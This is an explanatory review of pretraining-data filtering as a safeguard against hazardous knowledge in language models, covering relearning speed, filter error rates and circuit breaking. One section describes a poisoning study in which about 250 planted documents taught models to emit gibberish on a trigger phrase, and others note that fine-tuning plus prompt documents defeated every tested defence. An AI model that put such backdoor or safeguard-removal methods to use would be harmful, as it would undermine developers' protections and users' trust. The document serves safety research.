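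A newer result seems to contradict this. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, and then trained the filtered models on medical papers. They counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's average error on such papers. These are the results for about 1 billion parameters:

| Protection | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 100,000 |
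| Removing documents, then suppressing knowledge after training | 150,000 |
| Removing medical tokens | 230,000 |
| Removing documents and suppressing knowledge during training | 2,090,000 |

For the last row, every fiftieth training step was followed by a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This made relearning about 20 times slower. When documents were only removed, a text the length of a short book could undo the protection.

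O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured average error on medical papers. A model can reduce that error by learning the papers' vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had little initial advantage in that style. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest. The model then needed 85 million tokens of biology articles to match an unfiltered model's error on them. Learning style probably helped less there, because the filtered model had already learned Wikipedia's style.

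Filtering pretraining data does not stop a model from using hazardous documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that supplying a relevant paragraph improves accuracy most on rare facts. A search tool could therefore supply much of what a filter removed, although a user with the same tool could also read the documents directly.

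Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts. But an attacker who trained the model further and also put documents in the prompt defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### What a filter misses

An invented example shows how a filter treats rare and common knowledge. A dataset has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. The filter has a recall of 98%, meaning that it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones:

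- hazardous documents removed: 100,000 × 0.98 = 98,000
- hazardous documents missed: 2,000
- harmless documents removed: 99,900,000 × 0.01 = 999,000
- share of the dataset removed: 1,097,000 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1.1%

Only about one removed document in eleven is hazardous. What happens to a particular hazardous fact depends on how many documents contain it. If the filter's errors are independent, then:

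| Documents containing the fact | Expected number missed | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 200 | Almost 100% |

The filter will probably remove all ten documents that contain the rare fact, but it will leave 200 of the 10,000 that contain the common one. In BLOOM, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, cutting 10,000 documents to 200 would lower accuracy only from about 55% to 38%. Filtering should therefore work best on knowledge that appears in few documents.

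Each missed document also matters more for rare hazardous knowledge. If a filter misses one document in ten, the model still trains on a tenth of the original evidence, which may be enough for a model that learns efficiently.

The filter's errors are also unlikely to be independent. A filter is a classifier, and Feldman's theory predicts that classifiers do worst on kinds of example that were rare in their training data. A hazardous document in an uncommon language or with unusual terminology is therefore more likely to get through. If the filter catches only half of such documents, about five of the ten will remain, even though its overall recall is 98%.

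Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents written by a language model. But when they combined it with a slightly less accurate one to filter real data, a model trained on the result scored slightly higher on the hazard questions instead of lower. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

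Hazardous knowledge can also remain in short passages of otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French passages in English documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either remove a lot of harmless text to catch short hazardous passages or leave them in.

Experiments confirm that small errors matter. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text partly made up for a poor classifier but also hurt performance on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning Spanish, and filtering quickly became less effective once a few Spanish stories got through.

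Their alternative reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, lets documents labelled as hazardous change only those parameters, and sets them to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories also changed mostly the reserved parameters, so the method tolerated missed documents better than filtering did. It needed about 6% more computation in the Wikipedia experiment, and the models were small.

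A filter can also wrongly remove rare knowledge that is useful. A little-known treatment for a dangerous disease might appear in only five papers, all full of terms that trigger the filter. The filter could remove all five and still have an overall false-positive rate of 1%. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44% at 98% recall, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Tests of general knowledge would probably not reveal the loss of such a treatment, since they mostly cover well-documented facts.

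### Small shares of large datasets

The 2,000 missed documents make up only 0.002% of the filtered dataset, but research on sabotage shows why even a small share may be harmful. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added malicious documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

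About 250 malicious documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the malicious share of the tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the documents were just as effective.

One likely reason is that the phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so little in the clean text would have trained the response away. Eichin and colleagues similarly found that, on average, training on other data had almost no effect on the rare texts a model could recite. But in a separate experiment, in which a phrase made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

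Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger training set diluted their planted texts. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution in the sabotage experiments. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues also varied clean data fourfold for models of the same size, and the attack worked about equally well.

The task may explain the rest. All 250 documents taught the model one simple response, whereas memorizing a passage requires learning a long, specific sequence of words. Because the response was so simple, the attack does not show that 250 documents could teach a complex hazardous subject. Still, it shows that developers need to know how many relevant documents remain, since their share of the data can be misleading on its own.

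### The case for filtering and the doubts about it

Filtering has the practical advantage of acting before a model learns anything hazardous. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found ways around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the refusals with further training. Filtering also requires little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering can limit some dangerous capabilities and make open models harder to misuse, but it also warns of costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

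The method is better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to write abusive text needs no special information and can arise from ordinary language. Some models trained without toxic text have been easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar limit for image models, which still produced some unsafe pictures after training on data filtered for safety. Further training on safe pictures increased the rate of unsafe ones.

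Even for knowledge, the boundary between harmful and harmless is often unclear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, which require much the same skills. It also asks whether a model could acquire a dangerous capability entirely from harmless documents. A filter that judges each document separately would not prevent that.

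The largest uncertainty is how well filtering works in the most capable models. Apart from Anthropic's, whose size is unstated, the models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. All the experiments used proxies for dangerous ability. The trend Rathi and Radford found is encouraging, but they warn it could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses.

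Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered an open model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are very secretive about such filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and explicit content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

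Filtered models can still work with documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company whose model is available only through its own service could therefore keep dual-use knowledge out of the model, store it in a separate database, and give access only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.
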